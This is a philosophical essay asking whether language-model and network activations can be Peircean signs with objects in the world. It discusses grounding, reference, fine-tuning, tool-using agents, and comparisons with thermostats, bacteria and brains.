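When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features in a language model for California features, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". We would expect this result if the features stood for the state of Texas, but features that stood only for the word "Texas" could have produced it too. The model had learned about Texas mostly from text, where the word "Texas" goes with the word "Austin" about as reliably as the state goes with its capital. Since activations covary with words and words covary with things, either the word or the thing could be what Peirce calls the object of the representation.

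### Which link is the object?

Suppose the warehouse's night watchman keeps a written log, and a language model trained only on text processes the entries. One entry reports a fire by the loading door, and a pattern of activations that researchers have labeled "fire" becomes strong. In the normal case, the fire caused the watchman to believe there was one, that belief led him to write the entry, and the entry produced the activations.

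Covariation favors the nearer links, just as it favored the camera frame over the fire in the sprinkler network. Say there is a fire on half of the nights, the log is right 90 percent of the time, and the activations match the log 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the activations match the fire 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Their mutual information is then about 0.53 bits with the log and 0.32 bits with the fire. A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, guarantees this order. If the fire, *F*, affects the activations, *A*, only through the text, *T*, then

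*I*(*F*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *A*).

Covariation alone therefore never gives a reason to choose the world over the text.

A more useful question is when the activations would be wrong. The watchman might mistake steam for smoke, or invent a fire to cover up a broken door. In both cases he logs a fire when there is none, and the activations are strong.

| If the activations stand for | Watchman mistakes steam for smoke | Watchman invents a fire |
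|---|---|---|
| the words in the log | correct | correct |
| what the watchman believes | correct | wrong |
| the state of the warehouse | wrong | wrong |

In Peirce's terms, the activations may represent a fire by the loading door on both nights, and that fire would be their immediate object. Whether they are wrong depends on their dynamic object, which could be the warehouse floor or the page of the log. How the rest of the system uses the activations helps to decide which it is. Words about fire are a good prediction on both nights if the model only has to continue the log, but a mistake on both if its output calls the fire brigade.

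Peirce also required the interpreter to have some acquaintance with the object from another source. In his story of the two men on the shore, the second man can look at the sea himself, whereas a text-only model gets only more text about it.

### Missing indices

The philosopher Catherine Legg makes a Peircean case against language models in *Peirce and Generative AI*, written for Robert Lane's collection *Pragmatism Revisited* (2026). She grants that models capture symbols, because they learn in fine detail which words go with which. In her view, they lack the other two kinds of sign, indices to particular things and icons of logical form.

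Legg imagines a naturalist who finds a pink beetle and names the species. The name starts as an index, since the naturalist gives it with the beetle in view. People then add descriptions to the name and test them on further beetles. If a green one turns up, the description has to change. A model can be trained on every published description and connect the name with "pink", but it never encounters a beetle that could show a description to be wrong.

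*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) recounts an example that the philosopher John Perry used to show that descriptions cannot replace indices. A shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that someone is making a mess. He stops to check his own cart only when he thinks "I am making a mess." A text-only model could likewise have learned a great deal about warehouse fires and still have no connection with the one that started tonight. Legg's argument is strongest for particular things like this fire. It is less clear that a state needs such a connection to stand for fire in general.

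Legg takes ChatGPT's tendency to make up answers as a sign that it lacks indices, and cites OpenAI's admission in 2022 that one stage of its training had no source of truth. That admission no longer describes the field, because developers now also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Made-up answers are also weaker evidence of missing indices than they seem. If a model says that Lyon is the capital of France, its answer is false because it is about France. A statement only about word patterns could not be false in that way. Such errors show that nothing corrected the model, but they don't show that its words have no object.

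Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, argue that ordinary conversation already involves icons and indices. If so, either the man in Searle's room partly understands Chinese, or the test excludes much of what people do with language. If a user asks a language model "How many words are in this sentence?", the word "this" points to something the model has received. So even a text-only model has indexical connections, but they are connections to text.

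### The hall of mirrors

David Manheim starts from similar premises but is more hopeful. In *Language Models' Hall of Mirrors Problem* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), he argues that basic language models reflect only the linguistic surface of their training data. He says they have no indexical grounding in a shared world and take no part in the social process by which people test claims. His main concern is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. A model that has learned only how people put their goals into words may have goals that diverge from what those people value.

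Manheim finds no fundamental architectural barrier to improvement. He thinks that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), persistent memory and mediated interaction with reality are turning newer systems into "genuine Peircean interpretants". Not all of these help with the problem of the object. Only interaction adds a link to the world. A longer context window gives the model more text, and persistent memory stores mistakes as readily as facts, though it can make a correction last.

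In January 2026, members of Peirce-L, a mailing list for Peirce scholars, criticized Manheim's use of "interpretant". An interpretant is what a sign produces, so it is odd to say that a whole system could become one. Jon Alan Schmidt presumes Manheim means that language models might become "quasi-minds" in which signs produce interpretants. But Schmidt says that Peirce calls any actual effect of a particular sign a "dynamical interpretant", so language models presumably qualify already. This corrects the vocabulary but doesn't help identify the sign's object, because an effect can be unrelated to what the sign represents, as when a driver squints at the glare from a road sign.

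Schmidt takes Manheim to be asking whether models could come to experience reality, including its resistance when they are wrong. He doubts they could, arguing that they have no beliefs with habits of conduct that an "outward clash" with reality could confirm or upset, and that they can check a sentence only by comparing it with other sentences. He also argues that genuine semiosis is continuous, while a digital computer works in discrete steps. Jack, another member of the list, objects that there are only numbers behind whatever a system displays. He compares calling this thought to supposing that a television understands the people who use it.

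The arguments about discrete steps and numbers seem to rule out too much, at least for indices. A digital barometer works in discrete steps and displays a number, yet its reading is still an index of air pressure. The argument about the clash with reality is better because it concerns how a system is connected to things rather than what it is made of. It also allows that a system could gain the connection later. Schmidt himself notes that a proposition needs either an index of its dynamic object or a "precept for finding an index". An instruction to look at the loading door is such a precept.

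### Likeness and logical form

Legg's other complaint is about icons. She holds that in a true icon, some features of the structure force others to be a certain way. She develops this in a 2025 reply to a critic, which Gary Richmond posted on Peirce-L with her permission. There she writes that a language model does not treat a statement and its negation as irrevocably incompatible, but only as rarely occurring together, which could change.

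Taken literally, the claim that a model never completely rules out a contradiction is true of its output probabilities, because softmax, the function that computes them, gives every token a probability above zero. Legg's examples come from early models. ChatGPT told two researchers that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. On a 2024 test of propositional logic, ChatGPT scored 48 percent and GPT-4 64 percent.

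Those failures are no longer representative. By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems in research mathematics, and some of the proofs had passed a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A system that got each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a thousand-step proof without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

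However, a checked proof doesn't show where the logical rigor came from. If the same system could submit each step separately and try again after a rejection, it would need only about 1,010 submissions on average. The checker would then supply most of what Legg calls hardness. This would fit her position, because she sympathizes with Gary Marcus's view that progress depends on "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine networks with explicit symbolic rules. But Peirce did not require reasoners to keep their diagrams in their heads, and a mathematician who relies on paper is still reasoning. The proofs seriously weaken the claim that systems built on language models lack the discipline of logical form, though they don't establish which activations, if any, are icons of that form.

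Legg's critic, who posts as Ulysses, argued that a language model is an icon, a huge algebraic expression that reproduces the relations among words. Legg replied that such patterns of association generalize indefinitely, which makes them symbolic. Even if Ulysses is right, an icon of language has language as its object, so on his argument the model would be about text rather than the world.

Some of the structure in models matches the structure of things outside language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few color words with the numerical codes screens use for those colors, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well at giving the codes for other color words. Its training on text had apparently given it an arrangement of color words similar to the arrangement of the colors themselves.

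*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that semantic structure shared across different kinds of data, such as text and images, might explain how words get their meaning. If two systems arrive at the same structure from different data, a natural explanation is that the same world produced both kinds of data. But likeness alone does not determine an object. If twelve hues are equally spaced around a circle and we know only which ones are neighbors, there are 24 ways to match them with twelve words, because we can rotate the circle or flip it. Real colors are less symmetrical, but the difficulty is general. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many systems of representations can be coherent, and something must pick out the one that fits our world. In the experiment, the sample codes picked it out by tying a few of the words to codes that a screen turns into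 light.

Picca endorses the proposal that a model's output can be meaningful without reference because its words have coherent roles in relation to one another. This would make the problem less pressing. Such roles may be enough for some kinds of meaning, but not for Peirce's account, in which every sign must have an object.

### Grounding through training

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, since every word would lead only to more words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed to solve it by connecting symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the language-model version the vector grounding problem, because language models process vectors, or lists of numbers.

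Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a thought experiment in which two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It may use the word "coconut" appropriately, but it has never encountered a coconut, so its messages do not seem to be about coconuts.

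Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by separating five things that people mean by "grounding". Four connect representations with other representations: sensory states, other words, another speaker's understanding or the contents of a database. Each leaves open how those other representations connect with things in the world. Harnad's own solution has the same defect. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents.

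The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for grounding. The system's states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easier to meet, because people wrote the training text and their contact with the world shaped what they wrote. In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people also know quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, books and other people. They acknowledge that language models depend entirely on such intermediaries, a substantial difference from animals.

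Their main argument for the second condition appeals to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune models partly for factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so if training keeps a state because it helps produce accurate answers, the state's function is to carry information about the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this history is connected to the world only through the people who rate the answers. Theories of function became credible because they explained animals, which natural selection shaped through activities like feeding and fleeing, whereas fine-tuning selects for adequate language. He concludes that no evaluation carried out in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language.

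Suppose raters judge a model's answers to a hundred questions and are mistaken about five. One possible internal state tracks the true answers, and another tracks what the raters believe. The two agree on 95 questions, so training favors neither there, but on the other five it rewards the state that tracks the raters' beliefs. By the logic of selection, the state that survives has those beliefs as its object. But if a program runs the model's code, or somebody compares its prediction with a measurement, the five questions favor the state that tracks the truth. Cojocariu's objection therefore applies to training that relies only on approval, and is much weaker when success depends on something other than opinion. We don't conclude that a schoolchild who learns geography from a teacher's marks has beliefs about the teacher, but the child can also travel, and the teacher's errors can come to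 light in other ways.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough in formal domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

The same reasoning can apply to the warehouse. Suppose three watchmen keep separate logs, each right 90 percent of the time and with independent errors, and the model predicts what a fourth will write. If it copies one of the three logs, it is right 82 percent of the time. If it follows the majority, it is right about 88 percent of the time, because the majority is right about the fire on 97 percent of nights. A state that followed the majority would share about 0.82 bits with the fire and only 0.56 with any one log. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the three logs together determine the state and so share one full bit with it. But it takes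 at least two logs together to covary with the state as well as the fire does, and the fire explains why the logs agree.

So predicting text can favor states that track what the text describes, but this depends on the sources being independent. If the watchmen copy from each other, the majority account is only as accurate as the original entry, and tracking the fire no longer helps the model predict what they write.

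### Words borrowed from a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the word's history and on other speakers, not only on what the speaker knows. Somebody who remembers only Alfred Bray Kempe's name, and wrongly takes him for a chemist, has a false belief about Kempe because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from has a similar history, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

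If they are right, the octopus is a weaker example. It learned "coconut" from people who used the word for coconuts, so its messages may refer to coconuts even though it could not recognize one.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the same expression can mean different things on different occasions, that the speaker's intention has to settle which meaning applies, and that language models have no intentions of the required kind. A model's internal processing does settle which meaning its later words fit. When "bank" occurs near "river", for example, attention layers combine the two, and the model goes on to write about water rather than loans. Whether this process can take the place of an intention is a separate question. A person who borrows a name normally also intends to use it as others do. Training a model to continue other people's sentences makes its usage conform to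 theirs in a similar way, but does not establish an intention.

A bigger limitation is that Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion concerns words. If "Texas" in a model's answer refers to Texas because English speakers use it that way, the word could also refer to Texas when the model has no internal state that stands for Texas. For example, a lookup table that printed "Texas" would output a word with the same history. Activations are not words in anyone's language, so they cannot inherit reference directly from a community of speakers. The argument therefore supports a claim about what a text-only model writes, but the account based on training is still needed for its internal states.

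### Images

When a model receives live camera frames, light from a particular fire can reach the sensor and shape the model's activations. This gives the model an indexical connection to that fire, which a text-only model lacks, and goes some way toward meeting Legg's demand. The camera makes less difference on the two accounts of reference. The words in the model's captions have the same history with or without it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, since a model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels.

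Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained to predict the recordings of millions of people would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. It would still be trained only on recordings, just as a language model is trained only on text. They think the difference between the two is one of degree, since the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does.

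How developers train an image model therefore matters more than the camera. One common method trains a network to match pictures with their captions. If someone stages a photograph of a fire and captions it "Fire at the warehouse", the two match even though there was never a fire. As with the watchman's invented entry, the training counts the match as a success. The sprinkler network had a better standard, because its labels recorded whether the sprinkler should have opened. But if the labelers judged only from the recorded frames, a convincing picture could have fooled them too.

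### Tools and action

Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't by itself enable the model to refer to the world. In the Brains Blog summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if a model merely translates commands for a separate controller, the robot's movements don't give the model any new power to refer. They are more interested in recent systems whose training combines perception and action, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These systems learn from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and sequences of movements. Training may therefore preserve some internal states because they help the robot bring about a certain result. This argument is based on how the robots learn, and researchers would have to confirm it by intervening on the systems' activations. If training only rewards a robot for imitating recorded movements, its success again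 consists in matching a record.

Agents that use software tools are a more common case. Suppose the language model in the warehouse reads the watchman's entry about a fire, requests a reading from a heat sensor by the loading door and gets back "21 °C". The model still receives only text, but the air by the door produced this text a moment ago, so the text is an index of that air, just as the mercury in a thermometer is. Calling such a system's input "only text" describes the input's format and leaves open what its object is.

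In an exchange with Legg, Ulysses offers models that write code as an example of a connection with the world. Legg calls this "somewhat true" but says that real coupling is a continuous feedback loop. If she sees a yellow chair turn into a yellow snake, she reacts and tries to update her beliefs. She calls code that somebody tests only later "not entirely dynamic". Agents have narrowed this gap, because they can now run their code, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line within one session. The loop runs in steps rather than continuously, but a failed test is still a clash with something that does not depend on what the model wrote. Such a clash is also fairly close to what Schmidt says models lack, at least while the error message remains in the model's context and changes what the model does next.

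A stronger test would use conflicting evidence. Suppose the heat sensor reports 21 °C, the camera shows flames, and the agent concludes that the sensor has failed and requests a replacement. It has then treated the reading as a sign that can be wrong, so its internal state can be correct without matching the reading. Researchers could check this by editing the state that encodes the fire. If the state stands for the fire, the edit should change which instruments the agent trusts as well as what it writes. A text-only model can do something similar by comparing contradictory witness accounts, but it cannot get another reading when it has no more accounts to compare.

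Agents can also develop indices that they did not learn from people. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* describes agents whose tokens work as indices of their own states. An agent's private state determines the token through its policy, the learned rule for choosing actions. What the token refers to depends on which agent sent it, as with the word "I". These tokens are connected to something other than human text, but they indicate something inside the agent rather than in the outside world.

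When a model uses tools, it is harder to say what the sign is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, the whole system at one moment, or a loop that runs over time. In the warehouse example, the belief that the sensor has failed might exist only as a sentence in the agent's notes, with no lasting pattern in the network that wrote it.

A model's states might have objects that fit no human concept. Training might favor a state that tracks a feature of the world that is useful for prediction or control but has no word in any language. A researcher who tested only whether the state represented fire or the word "fire" could then reject both and wrongly conclude that the state had no object.

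## Does the test give the right answer for thermostats, bacteria and brains?

A criterion for signs is easier to judge on cases people already have opinions about. Most people would say that a human brain has states that stand for things and that a thermostat does not, but would hesitate over a bacterium. Peirce's account yields at least three criteria, depending on how much of it we keep.

The formal version requires only that a state, its source and its effect form an irreducible triad. The consumer version also requires some part of the system to use the state to do something. The purpose version further requires this use to serve a purpose and follow a habit that the system can correct.

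The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms and switches the heater off at 20 °C. The bacterium swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing a random direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so on average it drifts toward the sugar. The trained network is the one in the warehouse, with its weights fixed.

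| | Formal version | Consumer version | Purpose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | pass | pass | fail |
| Bacterium | pass | pass | has a purpose, but barely corrects itself |
| Human brain | pass | pass | some states pass |
| Trained network | pass | pass | fail, unless training counts as part of the system |

### What the formal version admits

The room's warmth bends the strip, and the strip switches off the heater. Because the strip occurs in both clauses, the relation contains a threefold identity by Koshkin's accounting, as the domino relation does. The same is true of sugar, receptor and swimming motor in the bacterium, of light, nerve cell and eye movement in a person, and of fire, unit and valve in the warehouse. It is also true when sunlight warms a stone and the stone melts the snow around it. Almost any cause whose effect has a further effect will pass the test, so we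 learn very little from a pass.

We could tighten the formal version by requiring a triad that, like exclusive-or, can't be recovered from lists of pairs. But a thermostat with a dial contains such a triad. Its heater is on whenever the room is colder than the dial setting. At 18 °C, the heater is on if the dial is at 20 and off if the dial is at 17. With the dial at 20, it is on at 18 °C and off at 22 °C. Neither the temperature nor the dial alone determines whether the heater is on, and the relation among the three is irreducible under both composition and projection. The stricter test would therefore admit the thermostat, but it would exclude one of Peirce's favorite examples of a sign, the weathercock, if the weathercock always agrees with the wind and its reader always agrees with the weathercock.

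### What the consumer version admits

Requiring a consumer rules out some of the worst cases, such as the warm stone, because nothing in the snow is there to use the stone's warmth. But the thermostat's switch is there to respond to the strip, just as the bacterium's motor is there to respond to its receptors and the valve to the fire unit. The thermostat therefore passes the test, although Peirce contrasted automatic temperature regulation with the action of a sign.

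One could accept this and say that the strip represents the temperature, but this faces Ramsey's objection that the expansion of the metals and the wiring of the switch already explain everything the thermostat does. For the word "represents" to add something to that explanation, the test has to require more of the consumer.

### What the purpose version shuts out

The thermostat fails the purpose version of the test because keeping the room comfortable is its owner's purpose. If 20 °C turns out to be too warm, the owner has to change the setting, whereas a person who mistakes steam for smoke can look again and be more careful next time.

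Even in people, many states fail the test. If you draw two equal lines and put arrowheads on the ends of one and reversed arrowheads on the ends of the other, the lines look unequal, even after you have measured them. You have corrected your judgment, but your visual system keeps producing the same state. Cognitive scientists would normally say that this state misrepresents the lengths. But if a sign requires a correctable habit, the state is not a sign and misrepresents nothing, which is how Short treats the image on the frog's retina. We could instead count the visual state as a sign because the whole person can correct the final judgment, but then it is hard to exclude the states of a network whose engineers can retrain it.

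The bacterium is difficult for another reason, which is that it constantly corrects its course but not the rule it follows. It tumbles sooner when the sugar thins out, but some chemicals that aren't food also fit a sugar receptor and attract it. A population may lose this response over many generations, but a single bacterium has no good way to discover its mistake. Whether the bacterium passes depends on whether a purpose that comes from natural selection is enough, so the purpose version only moves the dispute from what a sign is to what a purpose is.

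### A definition based on selection

Southgate and Robinson (2010), in *Interpretation and the Origin of Life*, try to define interpretation without assuming a mind. Building on Short's account of purpose, they say that a response, *R*, is an interpretant of *X* as a sign of an object, *O*, if and only if:

1. The entity has a property, *Q*, of changing its state in response to *X*, and *R* is an instance of this change.
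2. *R* tends to make an outcome of some general type, *P*, more likely, and this tendency depends on a relation between *X* and *O* in which *X* can occur without *O*.
3. Selection has favored *Q* because its instances tend to bring about *P*.

Southgate and Robinson's main example is an amoeba that crawls toward a chemical given off by its prey. The swimming bacterium also fits. *X* is the rising concentration, *O* is food ahead, *R* is a longer run, and *P* is nourishment. A single response may be completely mechanical, and the individual doesn't have to correct anything, because selection does the correcting.

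Southgate and Robinson test the definition on a thermostat. A strip of two metals that formed by chance in nature would bend when it warmed, but nothing would have selected it for doing so. Once somebody builds the strip into a thermostat, it meets the third condition but fails the second, because it responds directly to the temperature it controls and nothing can come between sign and object. If the thermostat hangs in a draughty corner and its owner wants to protect the houseplants, the temperature in the corner is a fallible sign of the temperature in the room, so the thermostat meets the whole definition. Southgate and Robinson concede this but point out that it does so only because a purposeful agent arranged things that way, and they call such cases surrogate interpretations.

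Under this definition, moving a thermostat across a room could turn it into an interpreter, though only a surrogate one. This seems odd mostly because the example starts with an idealized thermostat that has no room for error. The air beside any real thermostat differs a little from the air in the middle of the room, so almost every thermostat has some. The definition therefore includes almost all thermostats but assigns their purposes to somebody else.

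It is more useful for sorting mistakes. If the amoeba meets the usual chemical but there is no prey in that direction, the response was of the right kind and failed on this occasion. If it crawls toward a related chemical that its prey never gives off, the response is not specific enough. In the warehouse, the flapping tarpaulin causes the second kind of mistake, since its light differs from a fire's and the network fails to separate them. A perfect film of a fire would cause the first kind. Strictly, the tarpaulin case doesn't meet the third condition, because selection never favored a response to tarpaulins. Southgate and Robinson acknowledge this problem and deal with it by distinguishing proper from non-proper interpretation.

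They also compare interpretation to a wager. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, starts swimming toward light after only a few photons hit its light-sensitive spot. It spends energy on the chance that many more photons will reach the part of the cell that turns light into food. They say that such a response evolves because it has succeeded more often than it has failed. That is stricter than it needs to be. If the response costs *c*, success brings a gain of *g*, and the probability of success is *p*, the response pays on average whenever

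*pg* > *c*.

If success gains ten times what acting uses up, any chance of success above 10 percent is enough to justify acting. The same reasoning applies to a fire unit that gives mostly false alarms because its training penalized missed fires heavily.

Whether the trained network meets the definition depends on which outcome *P* training selected for. The network responds to orange flicker, which is a fallible sign of fire, and training shaped that response. But the frames were recordings, so no valve opened and no fire went out during training. The program selected weights that matched the labels. If *P* is matching the labels, the network meets the definition because of its training. If *P* is putting out fires, that purpose comes from the engineers who chose the labels and connected the valve, and the network is a surrogate, like the thermostat among the houseplants.

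The definition can also apply to activations. In one of Southgate and Robinson's examples, a nerve cell responds to a chemical transmitter as a sign that the neighboring cell has fired. This sign is fallible, and some antidepressants exploit that by slowing the removal of the transmitter, so it is present when the neighbor hasn't fired recently. In the warehouse network, the fire unit's activation can't be a sign that the unit has fired, because the activation is the unit's output and neither can occur without the other. It can be a sign of fire, because the unit can be active when there is no fire.

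The definition has the awkward consequence that very small things can interpret. Southgate and Robinson suggest that a single molecule with two possible shapes could do it. They propose to evolve an RNA molecule in the laboratory that changes shape when it binds manganese, under conditions where manganese usually signals a good moment for copying. They also ran a computer model of "autocells", hypothetical clusters of molecules from before the first living things. Under suitable conditions, clusters that broke apart in response to a chemical cue formed at a higher rate than clusters that broke apart at random. This indicates that responding to a cue can be an advantage, but whether the response is an interpretation depends on accepting the definition. Southgate and Robinson allow that some readers may prefer the word "protointerpretation" for such cases.

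### If networks fail, do brains fail too?

The novelist Walker Percy based much of his writing about language on Peirce's division between dyadic and triadic events. In a passage reproduced in *Walker Percy Wednesday 172* (2018), he quotes Peirce's statement that all brute action takes place between two subjects or results from actions that do. The joint influence of a sign, its object and its interpretant, by contrast, is not "resolvable into actions between pairs". This suggests a quick argument against networks:

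1. The action of a sign does not resolve into actions between pairs.
2. Everything that happens in a network does, because the charges in a computer chip push and pull each other in pairs and the larger effects are sums of these.
3. Therefore, no sign acts in a network.

The second premise is just as plausible for a brain as for a network, since charged atoms cross membranes and transmitter molecules bind to receptors. It would follow that no sign acts in a brain, although human thought was Peirce's clearest example of sign action. Something must therefore be wrong with the argument, so it no longer counts against networks. Finding forces that do not act in pairs would not help, because the three-particle forces that physicists recognize inside atomic nuclei also act in stones.

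According to the reply from final causation, the mistake is about what "resolve" means. Even if every step is a push between two things, an explanation by selection also cites a general type of outcome, as in Short's example of the heart. A critic could answer that selection also consists of particular events, such as one bacterium reaching the sugar and dividing while another starves. But the same disposition would have spread for the same reason if different individuals had lived and died, and a list of the deaths does not include that reason.

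This reply seems correct, but it changes the first premise to the claim that explaining a sign requires a general type of outcome, which the theorems about triads don't support. The reply also works equally well for the brain and the network. If the engineers had shown the training frames in a different order, some unit would probably still have come to respond to fire, and for the same reason.

Another reply appeals to levels of description. Herrmann-Pillath and Salthe (2010), in *Triadic Conceptual Structure of the Maximum Entropy Approach to Evolution*, say that a sign supervenes on physical mechanisms, meaning that the sign cannot differ unless the mechanisms do, although many physical states can realize the same sign. Temperature works this way. The molecules of a gas mostly collide two at a time and no single molecule has a temperature, but the gas does. Atã and Queiroz, in *Emergent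 Sign-Action*, similarly argue that we cannot infer the action of a sign from the components of one triad alone, and must also look at the processes below the triad and the larger network of signs around it.

The neuron is a good test of this reply. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin report that the philosopher Cao likened a single neuron to the man in Searle's Chinese Room, because it takes inputs and produces suitable outputs in total ignorance of the world outside. Cao suggests that if the neuron represented anything, it would be something like "I'm active!" She finds richer meaning only in the whole organism, which is flexible and can act. A hidden unit knows no more about fire than a neuron does, so if the neuron's ignorance doesn't show that a person can't represent fire, the unit's ignorance doesn't show that the network can't.

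However, the thermostat also has levels, since many arrangements of atoms produce the same bend in the strip. The appeal to levels removes an objection to signs in networks but gives no reason to think networks contain any. If Cao is right, the appeal also makes it less likely that a single activation is a sign, because the sign would belong to a larger system.

### Who fills the third place?

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates brains from computers in a different way. He argues that computation is relative to an observer, because physics describes voltages but not zeros and ones, and a voltage counts as a zero only if somebody treats it that way. By the standard definition of computation, Searle argues, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. The owner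 of a shop-bought computer interprets its states, but Searle asks who the user of a brain could be. Positing a little reader inside the head only raises the same question about that reader. In Peirce's terms, Searle's view would mean that the third place in a machine's triads belongs to whoever describes the machine.

If the engineers swapped the labels zero and one for every voltage in the sprinkler's chip, their description of the arithmetic would change, but the valve would still open for the same frames. Similarly, no relabeling of the molecules in Searle's wall would make the wall put out a fire. Searle grants that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. He thinks the deeper problem remains, because someone still has to assign the computation. But he also says that thermostats, unlike computers, belong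 to a class that we define by physical effects. A device that opens a valve when there is a fire belongs to such a class too, so the activation and its effect on the valve exist whether or not anybody describes them.

The claim that the valve *should* have stayed shut for the tarpaulin may depend on an observer. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, explains that Searle regards all functions as observer-relative, even those of organs. On this view, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood presupposes that survival is valuable. If Searle is right, selection supplies only a causal history, and people add the purpose when they describe it. The purpose version would then lose its basis for bacteria as well as for networks.

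Kroes objects that Searle does not explain what gives an object its proper function. A coin has the right shape to turn a screw, but it isn't a screwdriver, so physical features alone don't determine proper function. Appealing to people's intentions leaves open whose intentions count. Suppose the warehouse owner starts using the fire unit to record sunsets. The engineers would call its response to a sunset a false alarm, but the owner would call it a success. The unit's history gives some reason to side with the engineers, since fires shaped its weights.

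The way a bacterium keeps itself alive may provide a better answer to Searle. In *An outline of basic semiotic concepts for biosemiotics*, Vehkavaara treats signs as objective natural phenomena that need no human interpreter, and bases them on how living systems maintain themselves. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food stops existing, whether or not anyone cares. The warehouse network's weights stay on the disk even if it keeps soaking tarpaulins, and if the owner deletes it, the owner is applying their own standards. Of the replies to Searle, this one gives the clearest reason for ranking a bacterium above both a thermostat and a trained network. It works less well for human thoughts about things that make no difference to survival, such as very large prime numbers.

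Searle's own criterion is consciousness. He argues that the brain's specific biology causes conscious experiences, and that these don't depend on an outside observer's interpretation. This criterion would also answer the argument about pairs, since two systems can both work by pairwise forces while only one of them is conscious. But Peirce declined to make consciousness the deciding condition.

### Cognition without content

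All three versions assume that brains contain states that stand for things. Hutto and Myin deny this. They hold that neural activity covaries with the world and influences what an organism does, but has no content, by which they mean a specification of how things are that could be true or false. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* illustrates the contrast with smoke, which may indicate fire without having the content that there is a fire.

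The Hard Problem of Content is Hutto and Myin's name for the task of getting from covariation to truth. Roberts (2013), reviewing their earlier book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, explains why they think a consumer does not solve it. A frog's biology may settle that its state is directed at flies, but not whether the state presents them as flies, as food or as small dark things. Hutto and Myin keep the biological function and drop the content. A review of their later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, calls the resulting view "teleosemiotics". On this view, a state can have the function of targeting something without describing it.

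Content does exist on this view, but it comes from social practices in which people make claims and hold each other to the truth. In *A twofold tale of one mind*, Myin and van den Herik (2020) compare a chess player who checkmates an opponent with a toddler who copies the same movements without checkmating anybody. They attribute the difference to the context and to how each person came to be in it, not to an extra ingredient in the player's head. Likewise, a person who says "Snow is white" makes a contentful claim, but no inner state carries the content.

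By this standard, the thermostat, the bacterium and the warehouse network have no contentful states, and neither does the brain considered on its own. A sentence from a language model might have content if the model counted as taking part in a truth-telling practice, but the model's activations still would not. Hutto and Myin could say that the experiment that replaced Texas with California changed a state that covaries with Texas and influences the answer. The researchers needed the label "California" to predict the answer "Sacramento", but it doesn't follow that the model needed the label.

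Roberts finds their criticism of other theories mostly convincing but their alternative underdeveloped. If perception doesn't represent how things are, it is hard to explain the difference between seeing correctly and having an illusion. They also say little about how language acquires content, though they demand that explanation from everyone else. *Debunking enactivism* (Matthen 2014) argues that their theory can't distinguish cognition from other bodily engagements, such as wrestling. Matthen adds that explaining choice requires representations that interact according to their meanings. Somebody escaping from the warehouse, for example, has to combine the fact that the fire is near the loading door with the fact that the side door is locked.

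This dispute affects Peirce's theory less than it might seem, because Peirce counts the officer's order "Ground arms!" as a sign with an interpretant even though it is neither true nor false. A bacterium could therefore respond to a sign of food without asserting anything, and its mistake would be a failure to reach food, not a false belief about where food is. This is enough for a simple kind of error, but it seems insufficient for the language models that gave a wrong answer because their activations encoded a person's old country of citizenship. That error was specific and combined with other information to produce the answer.

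### What a pass would imply about consciousness

None of the three versions mentions experience, and Peirce said that an interpretant need not be a change in consciousness. A network that passed even the purpose version might still feel nothing. A single molecule could satisfy Southgate and Robinson's definition, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the molecule has experiences.

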